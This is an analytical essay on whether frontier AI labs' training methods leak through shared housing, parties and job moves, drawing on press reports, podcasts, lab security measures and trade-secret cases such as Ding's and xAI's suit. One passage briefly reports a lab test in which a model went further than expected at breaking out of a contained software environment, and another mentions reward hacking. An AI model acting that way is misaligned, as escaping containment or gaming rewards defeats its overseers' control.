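The calculation treats every disclosure alike, whether the outsider hears a vague idea or a list of settings, and whether they work for a rival lab or a bank. In practice, the larger group would often know only the high-level idea, while the smaller group would know the details. More people could therefore disclose the high-level idea, which is also the easiest part of a method to explain.

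### How much time a listener gains

A second example, again with invented numbers, shows how much time a rival could save by hearing about a method. Suppose a rival lab would have developed the method on its own in month 9. One of its researchers hears the idea at a party in month 2, and the lab needs three months to make it work. The lab then has the method in month 5, four months earlier than it otherwise would have.

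If the researcher hears the idea in month 6 instead, the rival gains nothing, because it would have finished in month 9 anyway. It also gains nothing if it was already close enough to have the method by month 5. So a secret can leak without affecting the competition. Whether it does depends on the rival's own progress, which outsiders rarely know.

The time a rival needs to make the idea work depends on how much the speaker reveals. If the rival hears only a high-level idea and needs six months to develop it, it gains one month. If the speaker also describes the settings that worked and the experiments that failed, the rival might need only one month and gain six. A remark like DeepSeek's warning about reward hacking could make such a difference.

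The strongest labs can probably use a leaked idea fastest, but they are also the most likely to find it soon by themselves. Suppose a very capable rival hears about a method in month 2 and builds it in one month. If it would otherwise have had the method in month 4, it gains only one month. A weaker lab that would never have found the method could gain far more, as long as it has the people and chips to make it work.

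The example also assumes that the rival lab believes what its researcher heard and acts on it at once. Party gossip doesn't come with test results, so the lab has to decide whether it justifies taking chips from other experiments. The gossip may also be wrong. If the lab pauses its own search for three months to try a garbled version that doesn't work, it will have the method in month 12 instead of month 9.

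## What have reporters found in the houses and at the parties?

Reporters have good evidence that AI workers from different companies live and socialise together, but much less evidence of what they tell each other about their work. The two most detailed newspaper accounts, from 2023 and 2026, contain no example of anyone learning a rival lab's training method from a housemate or at a party.

### Who lives in the houses

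MoxVib's *San Franciscos Cerebral Valley has become the AI neighborhood*, a repost of a March 2023 Washington Post article, has one of the few descriptions of who lived in a particular house. Moritz Wallawitsch, a German start-up founder, spent a couple of months in 2021 at Genesis House in San Francisco, when about half the residents were AI researchers, including some from OpenAI. Fortune (2023) described the 21-bedroom building as reportedly the biggest of the hacker houses. If each resident had a room, around ten AI researchers may have lived there at once. The Post doesn't say where the other researchers worked, so we can't tell whether OpenAI's researchers were living with people from Google or another competitor.

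Its successor, Neogenesis, occupied an eight-bedroom mansion in Hillsborough, a wealthy town about halfway between Google's headquarters and OpenAI's. It took the name AGI House in 2023. The Post credits Andrej Karpathy of OpenAI with starting it, but *Hay una mansión en Silicon Valley donde la élite de la IA*, on the Spanish technology site Xataka, credits another AI researcher, Jeremy Nixon, and lists Karpathy among the investors. Karpathy didn't respond to the Post. On either account, a prominent AI researcher helped set up the house, though he may not have lived there. *The Techbro Turf War Over AI's Most Hardcore Hacker House* (Emerson, Cai and Baker-White, 2024) described two rival houses that both claimed the name AGI House.

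*The AI party house where Silicon Valley networking has a dark side*, published by The New York Times in September 2026, contains the clearest statement that employees of competing labs live in group houses. Its reporters identified at least ten in San Francisco and Silicon Valley and wrote that plenty of others operate quietly. They described the residents as often start-up founders "or engineers working at OpenAI or Anthropic", but didn't say how many of each, or whether any one house had employees of both labs. An engineer at OpenAI might also know nothing useful about training if, for example, they work on its payment system.

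Demand for the rooms is high. The Times reported rents of up to $10,000 a month and waiting lists of more than 40 people for a single room. In 2023, rooms in Bay Area communal housing cost $650 to $3,000, according to a list the Post consulted, though the list covered many kinds of household. Some houses consider where applicants work and how technically skilled they are. Such selection could bring together people who know a lot about AI, but it could equally fill a house with ambitious founders.

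Other houses have a different mix of residents. In *The Chinese whiz kids of Silicon Valley*, published by the technology magazine Rest of World, Viola Zhou (2026) wrote about Chinese AI researchers who had come to the area to make their names. She briefly lived with some of them in a house that had once been Mark Zuckerberg's. In a passage that Longreads (2026) quotes, five people lived there when she visited. They included a man called Elvis and his younger brother, who was building an AI start-up, as well as a woman who worked in investment. So some residents had no lab's secrets to share, even in a house at the centre of this scene. That Chinese researchers live together is no evidence that any of them passes anything to China, though Aschenbrenner's worry about Chinese espionage makes it easy to read too much into such a household.

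### What people say they talk about

Wallawitsch learned about the latest AI breakthroughs in a Genesis House reading group that kept up with research papers. At the time, two years before OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4, a group could learn about many breakthroughs by reading what the labs had published. "When you live with someone, you're definitely more at the edge of what's happening," he told the Post. He went on to describe the advantage of meeting a roommate's interesting friends. He had also introduced a former housemate to an investor in his company.

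The Post comes closest to Aschenbrenner's claim in a passage about the group houses of the past decade. It reported that socialising there was a quick way to hear about jobs at top labs, meet investors and even gain "insight on technology from the people who develop it". The article gives no source or example for that insight. It need not have been confidential, since an engineer who worked on a published method can explain it better than the research paper does. Such an explanation could still save the listener weeks of work, and the engineer might reveal unpublished details without noticing.

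Most of the benefits that residents and visitors describe concern careers more than training models. Sofie Bukovska, who works at an AI film company, told the Times that a few months at AGI House had helped her career and that she had met AI executives and the musician Grimes there. Asterisk's *Better Living Through Group Chemistry* quotes the researcher Toby Shorin, who thinks group houses play "a pretty key role" in building the social connections that San Francisco depends on. Amber Yang, a partner at the venture capital firm Lightspeed, told The Information that keeping up with these communities helps her find talented people before others do.

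Jasmine Sun, a writer who covers AI culture in San Francisco, said in San Jose Inside's *Silicon Valley’s ‘Hard Tech’ Tilts Towards San Francisco* that parties, hacker houses and happy hours are "where they all mingle and exchange information." She didn't say what sort of information. News that a researcher is about to leave or that a start-up is running out of money may be confidential and valuable to an investor, but it won't help anyone train a model.

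There are plenty of occasions for such talk. Dozens of groups hosted some 75 AI events in San Francisco in a single September, according to Mission Local, from house parties to large gatherings at the Moscone convention centre. Not all AI events leave much room for gossip. At the AGI House event that the Post described, about 150 people lined up for a marathon coding session to build apps with language models like ChatGPT, which they could do without knowing how the models were trained.

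The labs support some of this social life. Xataka reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have sponsored events at the houses and organised hackathons with AGI House. According to the Times, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has advised a network of hacker houses called the Residency. The companies presumably want developers to use their models and good engineers to apply for jobs. Axios also describes frontier AI companies as investing in one another and buying one another's services. OpenAI and Anthropic employees who talk at a party may therefore be there with their employers' approval, though that doesn't permit them to discuss training methods.

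### How the reporters worked and what they could have missed

The accounts differ a good deal in how their reporters gathered information and in what they were trying to find out.

| Account | How the reporters worked | Sources | Confidential methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Post, 2023 | Interviews and scenes from a hackathon at AGI House | Six people quoted, none identified as a lab employee | No exchange described; a reading group discussed research papers |
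| The Times, 2026 | Police reports, court records and interviews | More than 20 people in the AI industry | No exchange described |
| Zhou, 2026 | Six months of reporting, including a short stay in a house | Residents and other Chinese AI workers; no total in Longreads' summary | Longreads' summary concerns ambition and anxiety, and mentions no exchange |

The Post quotes only one former resident of Genesis House, Wallawitsch, who was a founder. The other five people it quotes were founders, investors and an organiser of AI events. An OpenAI researcher who lived there might have remembered conversations that Wallawitsch never heard.

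The Times had more sources and official documents, but it was investigating harassment, damage and disputes between residents. The police logs are useful evidence that the parties happened, since at least 17 of the 37 incidents that Hillsborough police logged at AGI House from 2022 onwards involved complaints about large parties and events. But neighbours call the police about noise, so the logs are unlikely to record a guest describing a training run. The court case between the house's manager, Rocky Yu, and a former manager is about who owns the AGI House brand, so its records are also unlikely to contain a leaked method.

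Zhou was better placed to hear ordinary conversation because she stayed in one of the houses. But she told at least one housemate that she worked in the media, and people who know a journalist is present have a reason not to discuss confidential work. A reporter also might not recognise a secret. If one researcher told another that a clip ratio of 10 had worked, most people in the room wouldn't know that this mattered.

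Residents also have good reasons not to tell reporters about a leak. A researcher who admitted receiving a competitor's method from a friend could get the friend fired and draw both employers into a lawsuit. So even if leaks were common, we would expect few people to describe one and name the people involved.

Still, if secrets were available at "any SF party", a newspaper investigation with more than 20 sources would probably turn up at least an anonymous story, which a reporter could publish without naming the method. The lack of one is some evidence against the literal version of Aschenbrenner's remark, but much weaker evidence against the idea that close friends at two labs occasionally tell each other too much. If any reporter has traced a particular training method from one lab to another through a party or a shared home, the case isn't widely known.

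Claims that the houses are full of insiders also need some caution, because the people who run them benefit from seeming well connected. According to the Times, many of the houses are owned or managed by tech executives who hope to profit from creating gathering places. Landlords who charge thousands of dollars a month for access to important people have little reason to play down how much the guests know. AGI House's website named Marc Andreessen as a backer, but his representative told the Times that he wasn't involved.

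### Why it matters that many residents are founders

Journalists often use "AI people" to cover founders, investors, engineers and researchers, but these groups know very different things. The San Francisco Standard's *What is 'Cerebral Valley'?* describes founders living in 20-person homes. Asterisk describes Solaris, a Hayes Valley campus that aims to help people find and build their life's work in AI. Josh Payne, one of AGI House's original residents, told the journalist Suzy Weiss that the house was beginning to move into incubating startups.

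A typical founder in such a house builds a product on a model that a lab has already released. The founder pays the lab to use the model and may become very good at getting useful answers from it, but never sees the training data, the training settings or the failed experiments. A housemate who works on training at a frontier lab may know all of these. The exceptions are founders who used to work at a lab or who train their own large models.

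In some houses, the residents all work for the same company. The Post mentions Harvey employees who lived together because they were excited about growing the business, which builds AI models for law firms. They could discuss their work at home without telling a competitor anything.

A newspaper could describe a house as a home for people in AI whether its residents are mostly founders or all lab employees, but the mix greatly affects how likely secrets are to circulate there. In an invented example, two houses each have ten residents, who form 45 possible pairs. In the first house, eight are founders and two work at frontier labs, so only one pair consists of two lab employees, and they may work for the same lab. In the second, five work at OpenAI and five at Anthropic, so 25 pairs consist of employees of rival labs. If one lab employee in five knows an unpublished method worth copying,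 the chance that at least one resident knows such a method is 36% in the first house and 89% in the second.

Founders can still pass on secrets. One might hear about a method from a housemate at OpenAI and mention it to a friend at Anthropic, perhaps without realising that it was confidential. But a founder who has never trained a large model would probably remember the high-level idea and forget the settings, and wouldn't be able to answer the friend's follow-up questions.

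Researchers from rival labs who live together don't necessarily share methods. For a method to pass between them, one has to know something valuable and reveal enough of it, and the other has to be willing and able to use it at work. Living together gives them more chances to talk, but also reasons to be discreet. If Anthropic suddenly adopted an unpublished OpenAI method, an OpenAI researcher known to live with an Anthropic employee might be among the first suspects.

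### Roommates and couples at competing labs

Detailed public accounts of particular houses tend to involve people who later became famous. To Vima, a Greek news outlet, published one in its Wall Street Journal section, about the rift between the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic. The reporters interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to the leaders, but did not say how many. They traced the tension to 2016 and a group house on Delano Avenue in San Francisco, where Dario Amodei, then an AI researcher at Google, lived with his sister Daniela, who worked at the payments company Stripe. The siblings later co-founded Anthropic.

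The siblings didn't work for competing AI labs in 2016, and OpenAI was still publishing most of its research. So the house on Delano Avenue is better evidence of how long the leaders of today's labs have known one another than of how secrets move between them. The Post also describes shared living as part of how both OpenAI and Anthropic began.

Knowing someone for ten years doesn't guarantee goodwill, either. At an AI event in New Delhi in February 2026, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, and the technology leaders joined hands and raised them above their heads, but Amodei and Altman awkwardly touched elbows instead. Their employees may get on much better than they do, but old acquaintances who have fallen out are unlikely to share their employers' secrets with each other.

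Couples who work at competing labs are harder to find in the reporting. The best-known public examples of close ties are still Aschenbrenner's engagement to Balwit and the home he once shared with Douglas, but Goldman's profile doesn't establish that either relationship linked employees of competing labs at the time.

Such households may well exist in a workforce this small and concentrated in one city. But most researchers aren't public figures, and reporters have good reason not to identify their partners and roommates without evidence of wrongdoing, so we can infer very little from the few published examples about how many such households there are. A lab could make a better estimate by asking its employees to declare close ties to people at competitors, but it still wouldn't know what they talk about at home.

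## What do people inside the labs say?

Several people with close contacts at the labs say news and high-level ideas spread socially in San Francisco. They offer much less evidence that implementation details do, and some think a rival's code is hard to get. Few describe anything they heard themselves.

### News about projects and training runs

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) gives one of the most direct accounts. Jeremie and Edouard Harris founded Gladstone AI, whose warnings about lab security The Washington Times reported in 2024. They write that they were receiving updates on labs' proprietary training runs as early as 2020, when they were independent researchers. Discussions with "the right friends at OpenAI" helped persuade them that year to work on AI and national security.

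They had inside information from lab employees but don't say what was in the updates. A friend might have given them a list of settings or only the news that OpenAI was training a bigger model. They add that the "Silicon Valley gossip mill" is still "a surprisingly reliable source" for people who want to anticipate the labs' next advance and know whom to ask, but someone can predict a new model without knowing how to build it.

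The Harrises interviewed more than 100 specialists for the report, including special forces operators, lawyers and data centre builders, so only some worked at a lab. Those who did revealed a few things their employers hadn't published. Some said that by February 2025 AI had written as much as half of their lab's code. The Harrises also learned of a test in which a model got much further than its developers expected at breaking out of a contained software environment. Some employees will evidently discuss confidential work with people they trust. But these employees were talking to government advisers about national security, and news of a worrying safety test wouldn't help a rival train a better model.

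Dylan Patel (not Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Aschenbrenner) runs the research firm SemiAnalysis. In February 2025, he repeated a rumour of this kind on the Lex Fridman Podcast, in the episode *DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*. "The word in the San Francisco street", he said, was that Anthropic had a better model than OpenAI's o3 and wouldn't release it. He didn't say who had told him. A competitor who believed the rumour would have learned that such a model existed, but not how Anthropic had trained it. Labs often finish a model months before they release it, which leaves time for such rumours to spread.

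Dylan Patel also said that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 20,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, for a couple of hundred million dollars. OpenAI left the hardware and training compute out of its technical report, so if he is right, those facts got out another way, though not necessarily through a party. His firm, SemiAnalysis, tracks data centres by satellite, among other methods, and sells what it finds, which gives him a reason to want to seem well informed.

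The other guest, Nathan Lambert, trains models at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its work. He recalled the rumours about an OpenAI project called Q-Star, which he said was "probably" the beginning of o1, the company's first reasoning model. If so, outsiders had heard of the project well before OpenAI released the model. But Lambert had to piece the rumours together to make the connection, and he was still unsure of it. The rumours may have encouraged other labs to work on reasoning without giving them a method to follow.

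### Ideas and training methods

Fridman asked both guests how hard it was to steal code and data from an AI company. "Code and data is hard, but ideas is easy," Lambert said. He mainly meant job moves, since companies offer a rival's best people more money partly to get their ideas. His example was someone who had helped Google's Gemini handle 1 million tokens of text at once and had then gone to Meta. He added that "everyone is saying" Meta's next Llama model would be able to do the same. People who heard this gossip learned what Meta might do, but not the method the new employee could bring.

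Dylan Patel came closer to Aschenbrenner's claim. He said "ideas are discussed a lot", including at house parties in San Francisco and when people change employers. He then brought up the "mythical honeypot", a spy who seduces a lab employee, and joked about how easily single men in their twenties are corrupted. He didn't give an example of an idea that had spread at a party, or say whether he had heard one there himself. He thought getting code from a rival company was "probably very difficult".

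Lambert gives a more specific account of some AI start-ups that had trained their early models on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation. OpenAI had banned ByteDance from some of its services for doing this. According to Lambert, people in "the AI culture" knew about the start-ups because "they just told us", yet OpenAI never banned them. The start-ups took a risk by revealing how they had trained their models, but the secret was their own, not a frontier lab's, and the technique was already well known. Lambert didn't name the start-ups or say where these conversations took place.

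Sebastian Raschka, a researcher and textbook author, also thinks ideas spread between labs. He said on a 2026 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *State of AI in 2026*, that no company would have technology its competitors lacked, mainly because researchers change labs so often. He expects budgets and hardware to separate the companies instead. Like Lambert, he was an informed observer who didn't work at a frontier lab, and he was talking about job moves rather than parties or shared houses.

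The lab researchers whom Harris and Harris interviewed have better access. They generally believed that some individual insights could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes. They should know how long their own ideas take to explain, but they were describing what could happen. The report doesn't mention a specific conversation in which someone passed on such an insight.

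As evidence, the Harrises point to DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1. They say three "conceptually simple" techniques made it use computing more than ten times as efficiently. Lambert was more cautious about one of them, multi-head latent attention. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that it saves 80 to 90% of the memory used by attention, the part of a model that relates the words in a text to one another, but warned that this doesn't make the whole model 80 to 90% cheaper. DeepSeek published all three techniques, so they are evidence that a valuable idea can be easy to explain, but not that American researchers give such ideas away.

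The Harrises also write that researchers recommend and hire people through their social networks, with little thought for national security. A party could therefore help a secret spread even if nobody mentioned it there. Two researchers from rival labs might meet at a party, and six months later one might recommend the other for a job. The new employee would then bring the secret to the other lab.

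The Harrises have an interest in showing that the labs are leaky, because their firm advises the government and they want much stricter security. They also go further than their evidence in places. They say we should assume that the Chinese government knows every algorithmic secret of every American lab and has passed them to leading Chinese AI companies, yet they admit having no specific information about which companies received them. Their first-hand account of the updates from 2020 deserves more weight than that claim, though it dates from when the labs were smaller and published more.

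### Insiders who think secrets can be kept

In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dario Amodei argued for keeping secrets. Dwarkesh Patel asked how Anthropic had stopped the design of its models from leaking when its competitors had been less successful. Amodei wouldn't comment on other companies' security. He said that Anthropic shared each "compute multiplier" only with people who needed to know about it. This was his name for a method that makes training more efficient. Very few people could therefore leak all of these methods, though more could leak one. Anthropic had introduced the rule over the previous few months, and he thought it made leaks harder, but he didn't want to "jinx" it by saying they could never happen.

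As chief executive, Amodei knew the rule firsthand, but he also had a reason to make his company look secure. He might not find out if the rule failed, because nothing would go missing if an Anthropic researcher told a friend at OpenAI about a compute multiplier.

He was less confident about companies without such a rule. If a company has 1,000 people and everyone knows every secret, he said, "I guarantee you have a leaker", and he was just as sure that it would have a spy. Anthropic had about 150 employees at the time and has grown enormously since, so it now depends much more on keeping its secrets separate. As an invented example, suppose a lab has 1,000 employees and 20 secrets, each known to 30 people, and nobody knows more than one. Then 600 employees know a secret. A guest at a party could easily meet one of them, but that employee could reveal only one of the 20 secrets.

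Amodei also described keeping a high-level idea private. Years earlier he had written a document about what he called the "big blob of compute", in which he argued that a few basic factors determine how well a model turns out, including its size, the computing behind it, and the quantity and quality of its data. He showed it to only a few people, and showed other documents to almost no one. Like Aschenbrenner, he took inspiration from Leo Szilard's secrecy about nuclear physics. He had still not published the document in 2023, although he doubted that anyone would learn anything new from it by then. It evidently stayed private for years, but we don't know whether its few readers discussed the idea with friends, or how much other researchers worked out for themselves. Amodei also had plenty of opportunity to spread ideas himself. The moderator of his 2025 talk at the Council on Foreign Relations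 noted that he had worked at Google Brain and OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic.

Some OpenAI employees couldn't have revealed much about o1 during its development because they weren't part of the project. OpenAI codenamed it "Strawberry" and allowed only employees with clearance to discuss it in shared office spaces, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. A person familiar with the rules complained to the Financial Times, "You either had everything or nothing." The complaint suggests that OpenAI enforced the rules, but also that project members knew a great deal, so one talkative member could still have done a lot of damage. Aschenbrenner's recollection that employees could look at other teams' work may also be accurate, since he left in April 2024 and may have had different projects in mind.

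Events after the release of R1 support Lambert's view that ideas travel more easily than code. DeepSeek published the model's weights, and other companies rushed to offer it. Lambert said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that most of these services barely worked and that they charged far more than DeepSeek did. He suspected that part of DeepSeek's advantage lay in low-level software it hadn't released. The other companies had the model and a paper about it, which is much more than anyone could learn at a party, and they still couldn't run it as cheaply. However, the difference in price may exaggerate DeepSeek's technical advantage, because Dylan Patel didn't know whether DeepSeek was making money at its prices.

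Insiders also often guess. One former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the company's leaders didn't care about espionage because they knew they would get away with bad security. He added that this was "just my guess" and that he had no direct knowledge of their thinking. In an earlier Gladstone investigation, a researcher passed on a running joke that their lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on all of its work. A guest who heard either remark at a party might easily leave out the "guess" or the "probably" when repeating it.

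Former security staff, who might know whether gossip was a problem, have often been more concerned with other threats. Jeffrey Ladish was one of two people on Anthropic's security team, both part-time, before he left in 2022. His talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024) describes Chinese hackers stealing designs for the F-35 fighter, spyware that takes over a phone without a click, and a hacking group that got into Nvidia by tricking people. He now runs Palisade Research, a non-profit that demonstrates dangerous AI capabilities to policymakers, and he wants far more spending on security. The talk was about the theft of model weights, so its focus on hackers is little evidence of whether gossip was a problem.

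Public testimony probably makes leaks look more common than they are. A lab employee who has been to 50 parties without hearing a secret has little reason to say so, and a podcast host has little reason to ask. But employees who did hear one have the same reasons to keep quiet as group-house residents do.

### What the labs do to stop leaks

The labs' precautions are indirect evidence, since a company is unlikely to annoy its researchers with restrictions if it sees no risk. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing several people close to OpenAI, that the company had overhauled its security. The work began in 2024 and sped up after DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports that OpenAI also vetted its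 staff more thoroughly. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* also describes biometric access controls and a rule that internal systems stay offline unless someone approves a connection. All three outlets were summarising the same Financial Times report, so they don't confirm one another.

The table shows that most of these measures guard against several kinds of leak. Its second column is an inference from how each measure works.

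| Measure at OpenAI | Leaks it could prevent |
|---|---|
| Employees need clearance for each project ("information tenting") | Gossip, employees taking secrets to a new job, spies on the staff, hackers using an employee's account |
| Only cleared employees may discuss a project in shared office spaces | Colleagues overhearing, and repeating, what they don't need to know |
| Stricter vetting of staff | Foreign agents, and employees whom a foreign state could pressure |
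| Internal systems stay offline by default | Hacking and the copying of model weights |
| Biometric access controls | Intruders, and employees entering areas where they don't work |

The restriction on discussing Strawberry in shared offices comes closest to addressing careless conversation, but it concerned colleagues in the same building, not friends at other companies. OpenAI would have had good reason to introduce project clearance even if its employees never went to parties, because any of them might join Meta or open a malicious email.

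GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us* reports that a hacker had already obtained internal secrets from OpenAI by breaking into an employee forum in 2023, and that the company told its staff but not the public. If employees had known only about their own projects, they would have had less to reveal on the forum.

DeepSeek's part in the story isn't evidence of gossip either. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which requires only the outputs of a released model, so keeping employees out of one another's projects wouldn't prevent it. The accusation may simply have made OpenAI's managers more worried about Chinese competitors and readier to approve measures they had been considering since 2024.

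OpenAI regards its own staff as a possible source of leaks. In a description of its security for partner governments, it lists "insider threats" alongside physical security, supply chains and advanced cyber risks. That term could cover an engineer who talks too much over dinner as well as one who copies files for a foreign government.

Anthropic's need-to-know rule is similarly broad, and works the same way whether an employee is careless, disloyal or under pressure from a spy. Amodei was clearly worried that employees would reveal secrets, but he didn't say to whom.

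If a company required employees to report a roommate or partner at a rival lab, that would be much stronger evidence that it was worried about leaks through their social lives. But the labs might not publicise such a rule. Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that companies have to do much of their security work quietly, while they can advertise their safety research to recruits.

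## Do the documented leaks run through social life?

Lawsuits, prosecutions and security incidents identify specific people and material, which most insiders' accounts do not. In the best-known cases, employees took or allegedly took files, companies hired each other's staff, a hacker broke in, and a lab released its own code by mistake. Nobody has claimed in court that a lab's secret was passed on at a party, in a shared home or through a romance.

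### The Google engineer who used Apple Notes

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on software for GPUs. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He copied data from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. This helped him evade detection, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing GPU and TPU trade secrets*. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

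The documents described Google's infrastructure for training and running large models, including its own AI chips, its GPU systems, a custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Most of this was implementation detail, and nobody could relay 2,000 pages of it from memory in conversation.

Ding wanted the material for a business. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, and then founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, a Zhisuan document from November 2023 mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors also said that while he was promoting Zhisuan in China, he had an intern use his Google ID card to make it look as if he were in the office.

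In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. His lawyers had argued that the documents weren't legally trade secrets and that prosecutors hadn't shown he meant to use them for his company or China, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026).

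The judge, Vince Chhabria, let the theft convictions stand. In June he wrote of "overwhelming evidence" that Ding intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). In August he threw out all seven espionage convictions because the evidence didn't show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison minus one day, more than the standard range of zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*

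The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage convictions, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

It is less clear whether anyone besides Ding received the secrets. He argued before the trial that he had never disclosed them, according to Courthouse News. In October 2026 the US State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, which it said had taken part in or benefited from the theft, and four companies connected with the start-up investor MiraclePlus. The claim about Zhisuan is a government accusation, not a court finding, and MiraclePlus denies having invested in the company.

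In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner called Ding's arrest "probably just the tip of the iceberg" of Chinese industrial espionage. Ding uploaded files for about a year, so his theft convictions support Aschenbrenner's complaint that the companies had weak controls, but not his remark about parties. The judge has since rejected the alleged link to the Chinese government.

### Engineers who left xAI for OpenAI

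Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025, alleging that he had admitted stealing secrets about its chatbot, Grok, to take to OpenAI. A month later xAI also sued OpenAI, pointing to eight employees who had left for OpenAI around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

Li allegedly uploaded xAI's entire source code to a personal cloud account. xAI obtained a court order that barred him from working at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed that its confidential information was deleted, and OpenAI then withdrew his job offer, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the American law firm Beck Reed Riden. The order protected xAI but weakened its case against OpenAI, because OpenAI could hardly have benefited from Li's work if he never started.

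Another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, did start work at OpenAI. He allegedly sent xAI's source code to his own device the day after he accepted OpenAI's offer, about a month before he started. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (2026), Judge Rita Lin thought this allegation didn't suggest that he had used the code at OpenAI. If taking the code were enough to make OpenAI liable, she reasoned, a company could be liable whenever a new employee had secretly taken something from an old employer.

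Two of the claims in Lin's notice come closer to social leakage. xAI said Li had revealed its secrets in a presentation while OpenAI was interviewing him, and that two other former employees had shared information with a third party. The notice doesn't describe how they shared it or identify the third party, who could have been a friend, an investor or a supplier. Lin wasn't convinced that what the two employees shared was a trade secret, or that OpenAI would have known that anything in Li's presentation was one.

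OpenAI argued in its *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) that xAI hadn't alleged that OpenAI itself acquired, used or knew about the secrets. Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI try again. She dismissed the new version for good on 15 June, writing that employers could otherwise face liability "any time they inquire about a candidate’s past work". Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that she found xAI had failed to show that Li disclosed its secrets in the presentation.

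A judge considering such a motion assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would be enough to win. So Lin ended the case against OpenAI without deciding whether Li or Fraiture took any code.

### Apple's suit over job interviews

Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed in July 2026, is about consumer devices, not AI training. But it contains the most detailed allegations of how one technology company might get another's secrets by talking to that company's employees.

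Apple alleges that Tang Tan, a former Apple vice president who is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, asked job candidates to bring physical components to "show and tell" sessions, according to Mint's *What Apple accuses OpenAI of in explosive trade secret lawsuit?* (2026). Apple also alleges that he used its internal project names when interviewing its employees. An interviewer who knows a project's secret name can ask better questions about it, and a candidate who hears the name may assume the interviewer already knows the project's details.

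The other main allegation is that Chang Liu, an engineer who left Apple for OpenAI in January 2026, downloaded dozens of confidential Apple files while working for OpenAI. He allegedly kept his work laptop and found that a software bug still let him into Apple's internal systems. He allegedly told a former colleague still at Apple that his continued access was "so funny". Hindustan Times' *OpenAI engineer’s ‘LOL’ message takes centre stage in Apple’s legal fight* reports Apple's allegation that she replied "I’m ready" and helped him get more information through her own laptop. She later joined OpenAI too.

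Of these cases, this one comes closest to a leak through a personal relationship. The newspaper describes the two only as former colleagues, so it is unclear whether they were friends outside work. Even in Apple's version, the secrets were in files, and the messages between the two helped one of them get those files.

OpenAI denies the allegations and says Apple is treating "ordinary job interviews" as theft. It also says that current Apple employees asked Liu to help them find material for their own work, and that Tan told his team not to use other companies' confidential information, according to Freedom Bunker's *Judge “Highly Likely” To Grant Apple Injunction As OpenAI Fires Back* (2026). Tan and Liu had not commented publicly when Information Age's *Apple sues OpenAI for allegedly stealing trade secrets* (2026) appeared, shortly after Apple sued.

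In October OpenAI accused Apple of benefiting from a leak in the other direction. It said an unnamed employee who had come from Apple sent more than 100 confidential files to personal accounts, returned to Apple and presented OpenAI's product plans to senior executives there. Apple says it found no evidence for this.

No court has decided either claim. Judge Edward Davila said at a hearing on 14 October that he was "highly likely" to side with Apple on a temporary order. OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed secrets while the case continues and to make forensic copies of 14 employees' devices, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*. OpenAI must tell Apple more about its recruiting and its employees' use of devices, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026).

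### A set of departures and two security incidents

Three senior executives left Thinking Machines Lab in January 2026, and OpenAI quickly hired all three. Brandom (2026), in *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster*, described their exit as "abrupt and seemingly acrimonious" and expected more employees to follow. His article appeared the day after the news broke and doesn't mention any theft of secrets. The moves alone are not evidence that the executives revealed anything confidential.

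In 2023, a hacker broke into an online forum where OpenAI employees talked to each other and got secrets from it. The hacker may have learned much the same things as someone listening to those employees at a party. OpenAI didn't announce the intrusion, so even a leak that a company knows about can stay out of public records.

In 2026 Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, its tool for writing software with its Claude models. A competitor could learn from the code how the tool works, but not how Anthropic trains the models.

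The table treats OpenAI's accusation against Apple as a separate case.

| Case | Channel | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and Google | Files copied through Apple Notes | Ding, for his own start-up; he denied disclosing them | Theft convictions stand; judge overturned the espionage convictions; both sides are appealing |
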